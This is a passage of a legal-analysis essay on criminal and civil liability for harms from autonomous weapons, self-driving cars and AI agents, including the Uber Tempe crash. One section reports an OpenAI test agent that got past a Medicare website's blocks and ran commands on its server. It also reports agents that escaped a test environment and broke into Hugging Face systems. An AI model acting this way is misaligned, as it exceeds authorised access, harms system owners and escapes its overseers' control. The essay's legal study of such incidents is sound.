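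### Could the weapon be the subordinate?

Buchan and Tsagourias try to avoid the problem by treating the weapon as the subordinate. They write about programs that attack computer networks, but most of their argument would also apply to a munition. Soldiers make their own decisions but are still subordinates, because they act within a system of orders, supervision and correction. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that an autonomous weapon does too, because its commander can give it a task, limit where and when it operates, and withdraw it.

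They offer two accounts of how such a weapon could commit a crime. One is that a machine can have knowledge, for example when it recognises a circumstance or has the consequences of its actions coded into it. Even if we accept this, it does not show that the munition committed a crime in the radar case. The munition classified the hospital's radar as a military one, so at most it resembled a soldier who had made an honest mistake.

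Buchan and Tsagourias prefer the other approach, which requires only a forbidden act. They draw a comparison with a soldier who kills civilians while mentally impaired. He may not be guilty, but a commander who could have stopped him and didn't may still be liable.

Spadaro replies that such excuses are exceptional among people, whereas no machine can form a guilty mind. Armies also decide where to send every weapon and when to withdraw it, but that control does not make a rifle a subordinate. Soldiers differ from munitions because their training assumes they have some common sense and basic morality, and because the threat of punishment can deter them.

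Spadaro also objects that a commander cannot punish a weapon or refer it to a prosecutor. Buchan and Tsagourias answer that the duty to repress crimes includes restraining them, which a commander could do by having the software repaired or withdrawing the weapon. This is a fair answer about repression, but it makes the weapon look even more like ordinary equipment.

A deeper disagreement concerns what the commander is guilty of. Some ICTY judges treated command responsibility as punishment for the superior's own neglect of duty, in proportion to the gravity of what his subordinates did. Buchan and Tsagourias rely on this view, which makes it less important whether the subordinate had a guilty mind. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible for the crimes themselves. If a commander carelessly supervised a machine and no one intended to attack civilians, convicting him of attacking civilians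 would exaggerate what he did. A separate offence of negligent command would describe his conduct better, but legislatures would have to create one.

The proposal is also weakest for the weapons that prompted it. Buchan and Tsagourias accept that effective control is doubtful when a weapon acts too fast for its commander or is out of contact. Their example is Stuxnet, a program that destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site and could not communicate with its operators once inside. They think a commander would have no effective control, and so no command responsibility, if a weapon pursued a goal of its own outside its orders.

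### What a court can expect of a commander

A commander who should have known about a user's crime is not guilty if he took all necessary and reasonable measures. The leading decision on this is Bemba's appeal. The ICC convicted Bemba in 2016 as a commander for his troops' crimes and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, but its Appeals Chamber acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two.

The majority held that commanders need not take every conceivable measure. They may weigh the drawbacks of each measure, including disruption to military operations, and choose the least disruptive one that can reasonably be expected to work. Judges must avoid hindsight and identify specific steps that a reasonably diligent commander would have taken. The majority also thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country.

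The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. According to the ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018), they noted that Bemba had not pointed to any investigation that he had attempted and found impossible. Amnesty International's international justice team also criticised the majority's reasoning in *Making Sense of Command Responsibility*.

The decision makes a specific warning very useful to a prosecutor. If the commander had read that the munition confuses harbour radars with military ones, the obvious measure would have been to order the user to keep it away from harbours until the developer fixed it. If this would have delayed him by only a day, he would struggle to justify not giving the order. Without such a warning, the prosecutor might have to argue that he should have ordered more tests or better training, and the majority cautioned against such lists of hypothetical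 measures.

The commander might instead have asked the developer to investigate an earlier wrong strike, and the developer might have done it badly. Bemba had likewise set up inquiries that achieved little. The majority held that a commander is not at fault merely because an inquiry falls short. The shortcomings must be serious, and the commander must know of them and have both the authority and the practical means to correct them. An officer without technical training might not recognise a poor investigation of a neural network, so his lack of understanding could protect him under this test.

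### Developers

Seixas Nunes, in *Scapegoats! Scapegoats!*, argues that designers and programmers should be considered potentially liable for war crimes committed by their systems.

Timing is an obstacle to holding developers liable. Under the Rome Statute, the conduct that makes up a war crime must take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. Bo and colleagues note that this may be hard to prove if the developers finished their work in peacetime. A prosecutor could reply that someone who poisons a bottle today commits murder if the victim drinks from it next year. The connection to the conflict is easier to prove if the developers were still updating the munition's software during the war.

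#### Direct commission

A programmer who secretly adds the hospital's radar to the munition's list of targets might commit the crime through the user, just as someone might send a bomb by an unsuspecting courier. The Rome Statute allows a person to be convicted of committing a crime through someone else, even if that other person is innocent. But the programmer must have the intent and knowledge required of any other perpetrator. Crootof likewise concludes that programmers and manufacturers can be directly responsible only if they wilfully contributed to the crime.

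A developer who sells the munition knowing that it can confuse one radar with another may be sure that some munitions will strike civilian objects. But the developer has not chosen an attack, a city or a war, so a court would probably not regard the sale as directing an attack against civilians.

#### Aiding and assisting

Supplying the means for a crime can amount to assisting it. Under the case law of the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda, the assistance must have a substantial effect on the crime, and the person giving it must know that it helps. In 1946 a British military court convicted two men whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz because it found that they knew the gas was being used to kill people, and it did not require that they share that aim.

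The Rome Statute has a stricter mental element, because the helper must act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Lawyers dispute what this requires beyond knowledge, but it would be hard to convict a developer who wanted the munition to hit only military radars. Assistance also requires a crime to assist, so if the user is innocent because she did not know about the fault, the developer who failed to tell her cannot be guilty of helping her.

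#### Ordering

Ordering a crime means using authority over someone to make them commit it. The ICTY required the person giving the order to know that a crime was substantially likely to follow, while the ICC applies its stricter standard of intent and knowledge. Developers rarely have authority over soldiers. A programme director might order engineers to build an unlawful feature, but would be liable only if they knew what crime it was for.

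Ordering a crime is a more realistic charge against the commander. But if he had read the report and his subordinate hadn't, she might not have committed any crime that he could have ordered. The prosecutor would then have to argue that he committed the crime himself by using her as an unwitting instrument. She wouldn't need to be guilty, but the court would judge the commander's own intent instead of applying the lower standard of command responsibility.

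Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that in very exceptional cases a programmer could count as a commander, if he controlled how the weapon operated and the officer relied on his programming without question. This depends on their view that a weapon can be a subordinate. On Spadaro's view, even the programmer's own superior would be liable only if the programmer had committed a crime.

### When nobody has the whole picture

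People may each know too little to foresee a harm that they could have predicted by sharing what they knew. Suppose the commander plans seven launches over the port. The munition errs only when harbour radars are within range, and then it errs half the time. A tester has discovered this fault but does not know where the army will use the munition, and guesses that one operation in 20 takes place near a harbour. An intelligence officer has a map of the port's radars but has never heard of the fault. The user knows the plan and the overall error rate of 5 per cent, but has seen neither the map nor the tester's findings.

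Assuming errors are independent, the tester would estimate about a 5 per cent chance of at least one wrong strike in the next operation, and the user about 30 per cent. The intelligence officer has no reason to expect one. Anyone who combined the three facts would calculate a chance of more than 99 per cent, which might well meet the ICC's standard of virtual certainty. But a criminal court judges each person's state of mind separately and cannot combine what they know. A state can be responsible on a different basis, as can companies in some countries.

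Knowledge is even more divided in real projects. Bo and colleagues point out that separate teams may develop parts of a weapon at different times and for different purposes, and that commanders may change its settings later. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons increasingly work alongside other systems, including AI that supports human decisions. One program might recommend searching the port while another selects the radar, with different people responsible for each.

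A commander may also learn of a wrong strike and change posts before doing anything about it. International judges have generally held that his successor is not liable for failing to punish crimes committed before he took over. Buchan and Tsagourias criticise this and argue that a successor who knows of past failures should have to reprogram or retire the weapon. The successor would in any case have a duty to prevent further crimes.

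Bo and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect everyone to know everything, because complying with IHL is largely collective. But somebody has to make sure that the people who know about a fault can reach those who plan attacks. Article 28's duty to find out comes close to giving commanders that task. However, a commander cannot be convicted under Article 28 if the failure to share information means that no subordinate is guilty of a crime.

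### Who had read the test report?

Suppose that, according to its test report, a munition picks the wrong object half the time when harbour radars are within reach. Without good reason to take the risk, the commander orders a single launch over a port that both he and the user know is full of these radars. The table shows the likely results under Additional Protocol I if a court follows the ICTY in treating recklessness as enough.

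| Who had read the report | User | Commander | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the developer | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Developer and commander | Not guilty | Possibly guilty of a reckless attack, but not as her superior | Probably not guilty |
| Developer and user | Possibly guilty | Possibly guilty if he had other information about what she was doing | Guilty of assisting only if the developer knew of the planned crime |
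| All three | Possibly guilty | Possibly guilty, for his order or for failing to stop her | Guilty of assisting only if the developer knew of the planned crime |

In the third row, an unread copy of the report in the commander's office would strengthen the case against him. It might still not be enough, because he could have learned from it about the munition's fault, but not that the user knew of the fault and was prepared to ignore it. In the last two rows, the developer's clear warning would make it harder to prove any intention to help with a crime.

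Under the Rome Statute, the user, commander and developer would probably not be convicted in any row, because a 50 per cent chance is not virtual certainty. If there were seven launches and the court considered them together, a user who had read the report might commit a crime, and the commander could then be liable as her superior. If only the commander had read it, the prosecutor would have to prove that he committed the crime through her. If the developer had never shared the report, the extra launches would make a wrong strike far more likely but would not make the user or the commander guilty.

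## How do ordinary criminal courts treat unpredictable machines?

Prosecutors in ordinary criminal courts rarely have to prove, as they would at the International Criminal Court, that the accused was virtually certain someone would die. National laws punish some reckless and negligent killings, so a court can sometimes convict a person who did not foresee the death. The best-known prosecution involving a self-driving car came after an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018.

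### The Tempe crash

The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The most detailed account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents but does not assign legal fault.

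The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet ahead and the car was travelling at 44 miles an hour. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
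| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounded and the software planned to slow down gradually |

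Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object, usually a stationary one. Its designers had also not planned for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's movements, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

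Uber's engineers deliberately programmed the car to wait one second before braking hard because they were worried about false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would only slow gradually, even though braking hard would have softened the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

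Nobody could have predicted that exact sequence of classifications, but Uber could easily have foreseen that someone would cross the road there. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for such pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that the company had not adequately managed the risks from its software's limitations.

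### Why prosecutors charged only the driver

Video from inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. Records showed that her personal phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting.

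The local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber, so they asked another county's attorney to decide on charges. That attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Polk, 2019), eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Her office gave no reasons, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. She returned the question of the driver to the local prosecutors and advised them to find out what a person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen".

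Prosecutors charged Vasquez in 2020 with negligent homicide, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020). In Arizona, this means causing a death by failing to notice a substantial and unjustifiable risk, when that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. The prosecutors therefore did not have to prove that she foresaw anything.

A case against Uber was legally possible. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions*, a company can commit an offence if its directors or a senior manager took part in the conduct, authorised it or "recklessly tolerated" it. Arizona's Court of Appeals upheld a water company's convictions on this basis in 2010, after a fatal accident in a sewage tank. According to PastPaperHero's *State v. Far W. Water & Sewer, Inc*, the court found that the company could be criminally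 negligent through its president and a supervisor. A prosecutor of Uber would have had to trace the death to decisions by people that senior, such as the decision to disable Volvo's braking. Proving that Vasquez was looking down was much easier, because a camera had recorded it.

Vasquez's lawyers disputed what she was looking at. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors, Kratter and Morrison (2022) wrote that she was only listening to the programme, on a phone lying on the passenger seat, and was looking at a work phone near her knee, which Uber required her to monitor for messages. But Vasquez had told the NTSB that the work phone was on the passenger seat and that she had been using the car's built-in tablet, which recorded no input from her at the time.

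No jury resolved the dispute. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, so she admitted to a more blameworthy state of mind than the original charge alleged. But endangerment does not require a death, and it carries a lighter penalty.

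### The duty to supervise

In December 2019 a Tesla driven by Kevin Aziz Riad left a motorway near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 miles an hour and killed two people in another car. The car was using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay alert. A Tesla engineer testified that Riad had a hand on the wheel, but the car's data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Prosecutors charged Riad with vehicular manslaughter but did not charge Tesla. NHPR reported that this was believed to be the first charge this serious against a driver using a partly automated system. Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received two years' probation.

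Chinese judges have taken a similar view. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published a guiding case, which lower courts are expected to follow in similar cases. A drunk man had fitted a device that made his car register hands on the wheel, switched on the driver assistance and moved to the passenger seat. The court held that he was still the driver and was guilty of dangerous driving.

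In all three cases, the person's duty was to watch the road, or at least to stay in control. Companies employ human supervisors because they expect the machine to make mistakes that nobody has listed in advance. A supervisor can know that looking away is dangerous without knowing which mistake is coming. A machine's unpredictability can therefore help the defence of a person who merely switched it on, but it strengthens the case against a person who had agreed to watch it.

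Experience with the machine is a poor excuse for looking away. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and her lawyers said there were no incidents on those trips. By the rule of three, 73 trips without a collision show only that the risk is probably below about 4 per cent per trip, and a risk near that limit would be far too high to ignore.

The duty to supervise has limits. If Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked lorry half a second before the impact, even an attentive driver could not have saved her, so inattention would not have caused her death. A supervisor also needs a way to intervene. The user in the radar case has none once the munition is out of contact, but a negligence standard would still affect how a court judged the launch. If the user never thought about the hospital, she is not guilty of a war crime. A court applying Arizona's test could still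 convict her if any reasonable officer would have asked for a map of the port's civilian radars, and if failing to ask was a gross departure from reasonable care.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and a human operator with little control may similarly take the blame for a failure and protect the company that built the system.

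Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, made much the same argument in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*. They wrote that Uber knew its software made no provision for people crossing away from crosswalks and that the car would delay hard braking, while Vasquez knew neither. They also argued that the grand jury had wrongly compared her with the driver of an ordinary car instead of with other people who monitor automated cars.

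The choice of comparison matters because people are bad at monitoring machines that rarely fail. If most people would have looked away, it is hard to call looking away a *gross* departure from reasonable care. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the *Arizona State Law Journal*, questions whether anyone in that seat could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But Vasquez would not have needed to react instantly if she had been watching the road, and earlier in the trip she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. That is hard to excuse as an ordinary lapse, unless she was following Uber's instructions to read messages.

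Her inattention was also foreseeable to Uber. In less than a year before the crash, the company had caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using phones. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. Yet it rarely checked the cabin videos, and about five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. If each operator looked away dangerously on one shift in 100, Vasquez could assume that any given night would probably be fine, but a manager with 40 cars on the road every night should have expected a dangerous lapse about every two or three nights. Morrison told the judge that a crash had been bound to happen eventually.

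Vasquez could still have been at fault, but so could Uber, and it was unfair to charge only her. A civil court can divide responsibility more easily. In 2019 a driver using Tesla's Autopilot reached for a dropped phone, and his car killed a young woman. In 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it as punishment. A criminal court does not divide blame into shares like this, and it cannot convict a company that prosecutors have not charged.

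### Moving responsibility to the company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can apply for authorisation of a car that can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. If the car is authorised, the company becomes responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the car is driving itself. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must take over within a set time when the car signals, or lose the immunity.

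The act gives the regulator its own sanctions rather than simply transferring the driver's crimes to the company. If an authorised car jumps a red light, the regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes, or suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation, all without proof that any individual foresaw the error. The act does make it a crime to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information, with heavier penalties if someone is killed or seriously hurt as a result. A company that honestly disclosed its car's weaknesses would not commit these crimes merely because the car later failed in a way nobody had expected.

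The immunity would not have helped Vasquez or Riad. The act's definition of self-driving excludes a car that someone has to monitor so they can intervene immediately, so a safety driver in a test car, or a driver using a system like Autopilot, would still be liable. The government announced in 2025 that it would start small trials of driverless taxis and buses in spring 2026 and bring the whole act into force in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable users-in-charge do not yet have the immunity.

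The need for such rules is clearer when nobody is in the driver's seat. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, Californian officers have been able to send the manufacturer a notice instead. The NTSB is investigating a more serious incident from early 2026, in which a Waymo car hit a student on foot in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. If the student had died, there would have been no safety driver to prosecute, and prosecutors would have had to show fault in the company or in someone who worked for it.

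### The Medicare breach

Software agents raise the same problem, and they often act without anyone watching in real time. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described the break-in as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

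OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public website, without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

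OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September. It sent the notice to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it the next day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around the website's repeated blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

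It is less clear whether anyone committed a crime. Australia's federal Criminal Code makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data. A person "causes" access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and starting the agent might be enough. But the person must also intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. An employee who asked for research on medical spending and expected the agent to read public web pages would have had neither the intent nor the knowledge. OpenAI has said that its models "took actions we did not intend". If that is also true of the people who ran the test, they have a nearly complete defence to this charge.

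A more serious offence covers unauthorised changes to data, including adding a file. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused knew the change was unauthorised, but only that they were reckless about whether it would impair the computer or its data. Ordinary negligence is not enough for either offence, and an employee who knew only that agents sometimes break rules would probably not be guilty of either.

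In the Tempe case, by contrast, Vasquez faced a homicide charge that did not require her to have foreseen anything, because the law on causing death includes negligence. Computer crime laws mostly target deliberate hackers, so they are poorly suited to careless companies. The difference would shrink if OpenAI repeated the test without better safeguards. In July, after the Medicare breach, the company admitted that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Its staff could no longer claim that a similar break-in surprised them, although a prosecutor would still have to prove they knew that particular test carried a serious risk.

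An Australian government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law is adequate for AI, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The government also plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. The legislation could make it an offence to run a powerful agent without reasonable precautions against break-ins. Prosecutors could then rely on what the company knew about its agents in general, without showing that anyone expected this agent to attack this website.

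### When is a company at fault?

Companies have no minds, so courts need rules for deciding whose knowledge and intentions count as the company's. American federal law generally makes a company liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work. Other laws focus on senior officers, as Arizona's does for serious offences. Neither rule helps much when many people each made a small mistake but none committed a crime. Pointing to an AI agent's actions does not solve this problem, because the agent is not an employee.

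Australia's Criminal Code goes further. For crimes of negligence, a court can look at a company's conduct as a whole, adding together what different employees did. Suppose an engineer at a car company knows that its software loses track of an object when the object's classification changes, a trainer knows that people often cross the test route on foot, and a supervisor knows that operators use their phones. None of them may be criminally negligent alone, but a court could find that the company was. For crimes of intent, knowledge or recklessness, a prosecutor can try to show that the company's culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, or that the company failed to maintain a culture that required people to obey the law. This could help with an offence like unauthorised access, though the prosecutor would still have to show that the company at least implicitly permitted it. A badly supervised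 test might not show that, even if it is strong evidence of carelessness.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use the AI system itself as evidence. The goals it pursued would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and the safety measures its makers built in for the standard of care. The court would then map how the developer, the company that deployed the system, its users and other AI systems each contributed to the harm. It would use this map to divide responsibility among the people and companies, without making the AI a legal person.

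Safety measures are the most useful of the three kinds of evidence, because people choose them. Uber's one-second delay shows what its engineers were willing to give up for fewer false alarms. A system's predictions are weaker evidence of what any person knew. The Uber car's software predicted the collision 1.2 seconds before it happened, but nobody at the company learned of this until afterwards. Its predictions would be stronger evidence if it had flagged the same danger on hundreds of earlier trips and the engineers had received the warnings. An agent's goals can also be misleading evidence of what people wanted. The OpenAI agent was evidently trying to get past the Medicare website's blocks, but that doesn't mean anyone at OpenAI wanted it to.

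Mukherjee and Chang test their framework on cases in tort, civil rights, constitutional law and antitrust. The framework may work less well in criminal trials, where a prosecutor must prove fault beyond reasonable doubt and a court cannot simply treat a machine's apparent purpose as a person's. Companies might also design systems to flag fewer dangers if every warning could later be used to prove what they knew. Courts could reduce that incentive by treating the lack of a reasonable warning system as evidence of negligence.

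A legislature could avoid these problems by making companies criminally liable without fault whenever their systems cause certain harms. Erdélyi and Erdélyi object that such strict liability sidesteps the question of foreseeability and could discourage useful innovation. Their objection is stronger against criminal punishment than against compensation, because making a careful company pay for the damage its car causes is easier to justify than convicting it of a crime that nobody there could have prevented.

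## How could anyone prove afterwards what was foreseeable?

The case against Rafaela Vasquez was fairly easy to prove because a camera had filmed her looking down. Investigators of autonomous systems usually have less evidence. They need to establish what the system did, why it did it, and what each person involved could have known beforehand. In the radar case, fragments on the roof might prove that the munition hit the hospital without showing why it picked that radar. Even a complete technical explanation would not show whether anyone had warned the user.

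| Obstacle | What did the system do? | Why did it do it? | What could people have known? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opacity | Little effect if the system recorded its actions | Investigators may see a neural network's inputs and outputs but not how it got from one to the other | Users may not understand the system, but test results could still have warned them |
| Variation between runs | A reconstruction may come out differently from the real event | A single replay can point to the wrong cause | People may have seen only successful runs |
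| Software updates | Investigators may be examining the wrong version | An update may have removed the fault or added another | Old test reports may not cover the version in use |
| Secrecy | Outsiders have to rely on debris, videos and satellite images | Outsiders cannot run the software | Manuals, warnings and test reports stay hidden |

Secrecy is probably a greater obstacle to proving foreseeability than opacity, which gets the most attention. A court can decide whether an officer had read that a neural network fails near harbours without understanding the network, but it needs the report and some proof that she read it.

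### What the machine records

Bo and colleagues describe how logs and auditable software could turn the "black box" of AI into a "glass box". A munition could record every signal it received, how it classified each one, its route, its software version and the settings its user chose. Britain told the group of government experts in 2018 that such records might even improve accountability. But a loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so its log survives only if it transmits the data first. If the enemy jams the connection, investigators may have only the launch settings and the debris.

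Bo and colleagues report two opposing views on whether autonomous weapons make intent harder to prove. One is that complex code hides what the user wanted. The other, which state representatives put to them, is that the user's settings record it. The settings would help if she had entered the hospital radar's signal as a target, but they would not distinguish a careful user from a reckless one, because both might enter the same search area and the same type of radar. To tell them apart, investigators would need to know what the user had read and been taught, for example from the weapon's manual, her training record and a log of who had opened the test report.

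Internal risk scores can also be useful evidence. Suppose the munition gives each radar a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be military and attacks anything above 0.5. If the hospital's radar scored 0.55, the decision was close, and whoever set the threshold may have to explain why they chose to allow close decisions. As with the Uber car's predictions, the score is no evidence of what people knew if nobody saw it in time. It also means little if radars that score 0.95 are civilian just as often as those that score 0.55.

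An AI agent can explain afterwards what it did, but that explanation is new output rather than a record, and it may sound convincing and still be wrong.

### Replaying the incident

If the munition did transmit its sensor data, investigators could run the software on that data again, but they might not get the same result. Timing and rounding can vary between runs, as they do when researchers give an AI agent the same task several times. The developer may have updated the software since the strike, or the system may have kept learning. The recording may also be incomplete, because many systems store only data classified as relevant.

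A munition's movements also affect what it senses. If the replayed munition turns left where the real one turned right, the recording no longer contains what the replayed one would have sensed next. Investigators then need a simulator, whose results are only as reliable as its model of the city.

Investigators can still use repeated runs to identify the cause of an error without understanding the network's internal workings. Suppose they run 200 replays of the last seconds before the munition chose its target, and it picks the hospital's radar in 100 of them. They then remove a nearby harbour radar's signal from the recording, and the munition picks the hospital's radar in only two of 200 replays. The estimated chance of the error is 50 per cent with the signal and 1 per cent without it. If the signal never prevents an error that would otherwise occur, the probability that it was necessary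 for this error is (0.50 − 0.01) / 0.50, or 98 per cent.

The same figures show whether testers could have found the fault beforehand. At an error rate of 50 per cent, five test runs near a harbour radar would have had a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one error. A developer who expected customers to use the munition in ports but never ran such tests would be hard to excuse. If the rate were one in 1,000, 100 runs would have had only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the fault.

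Failing to reproduce the error proves less. By the rule of three, 200 replays without an error suggest that the rate is below about 1.5 per cent. But even at a rate of one in 1,000, an army that launches 1,000 munitions has a 63 per cent chance of at least one wrong strike, so the strike may have been a rare event.

William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may give acceptable answers in tests for the wrong reasons, then later apply the same logic with disastrous results. He also argues that investigators can identify and understand human errors, whereas with AI they may not find out what went wrong in time, or at all. This probably overestimates how well investigators can understand human errors, since people forget, lie and invent reasons for what they did. Investigators can also often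 run software through the same situation 200 times and change one detail, which they can't do with an officer.

### What people knew before the strike

A documented failure puts an army on notice only of similar failures. An earlier strike on a civilian radar in another port would have warned the army about how the munition selected targets, but a report that one munition had failed to explode would not have.

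Even relevant reports may not reach the right person. Bo and colleagues note criticism that armies treat each investigation as a separate event and so miss recurring problems. For example, wrong strikes near five different harbours could be recorded in separate files. Some armies assess the results of every attack, and comparing those assessments would help to reveal the pattern.

Investigators also have to guard against hindsight. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who knew how an event had turned out judged that outcome more likely than people who didn't. They also tended to think they would have seen it coming. If one of 10,000 fault reports in an army's database mentions harbour radars, it looks like an obvious warning after the strike, but it may not have before. As a precaution, investigators could show reviewers the file as it stood before the launch, mixed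 with files on attacks that went well, and ask which attacks they would have stopped.

What a commander should have known also depends on the weapon's legal review and the instructions for its use. Boothby writes that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues are lawful, subject to any limits in those documents.

#### Does this discourage testing?

A company or an army may prefer not to write test reports that could prove it knew of a danger. Suppose a developer suspects that its munition malfunctions near harbours. A test would either show that the munition works properly there or produce a document that a prosecutor could use. If the developer doesn't run the test, it can still say that nobody knew of the fault.

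Courts can weaken this incentive by treating a missing test, like a missing warning system, as evidence of negligence, and by inferring that destroyed records would have hurt whoever destroyed them. These remedies work less well for crimes that require actual knowledge, because a person who never ran the test may not have known of the danger.

Another approach is to protect some of the evidence from legal use. The US military separates safety investigations from investigations meant for legal use, and witnesses in the safety investigations can speak in confidence so that others learn from the accident. American federal courts do not admit evidence of later repairs to prove negligence, because defendants might otherwise leave faults unrepaired. But too much protection would let a state hide what it knew in the name of safety. A reasonable compromise is to protect what witnesses say in the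 safety investigation but not the logs and test reports that existed before the accident.

### When one state holds the evidence

In the radar case, the victims' state has the debris and the bodies, while the attacking state has the software, the test report and the witnesses. The International Court of Justice, which decides disputes between states, dealt with a similar imbalance in the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case.

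In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. The court held that Albania's control over its waters did not by itself show that it knew about the mines or shift the burden of proof. But this control made direct evidence hard to get, so the court allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences had to "leave no room for reasonable doubt".

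The judges relied mainly on two groups of facts. Albania had watched the channel closely before the explosions and had fired on British warships there in May. Naval experts appointed by the court visited the coast and concluded that a normal lookout would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court found, by 11 votes to five, that Albania must have known about the minefield and was responsible for failing to warn the ships.

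The victims' state could argue along the same lines. If the munition had already struck civilian radars in three ports, and newspapers had reported each strike, it would be hard to believe that the attacking army had not noticed. This argument would extend the court's reasoning from control over territory to control over data, which seems fair because the victim faces the same difficulty in both cases. It would fail if this was the munition's first known error, because the attacking state's silence would be consistent with knowledge, ignorance or a wish to keep its technology secret.

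Britain also withheld evidence in the case. The court asked for certain naval orders, and Britain refused to produce them, citing naval secrecy. The judges did not hold the refusal against Britain and relied on how its ships had actually behaved. A court may therefore not assume the worst about a state that withholds its test reports, but withholding them does not guarantee that the state will win.

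### Easing the burden of proof in civil claims

People who sue over harm from AI face a similar imbalance. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) recommends changing liability rules to ease victims' burden of proof. The recommendation covers civil claims for compensation, not criminal trials or disputes between states.

In a negligence claim, the victim must prove carelessness, while in a European product liability claim, the victim must prove that the product was defective. In both cases, the victim must also prove that the carelessness or defect caused the damage.

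Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that proving fault, defect or causation can be very difficult when a system is opaque and unpredictable, keeps learning, and relies on statistical patterns rather than causes. They illustrate this with cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. Even if the defendant hands over its documentation, training data and logs, they argue, the victim's expert would still face serious technical difficulties.

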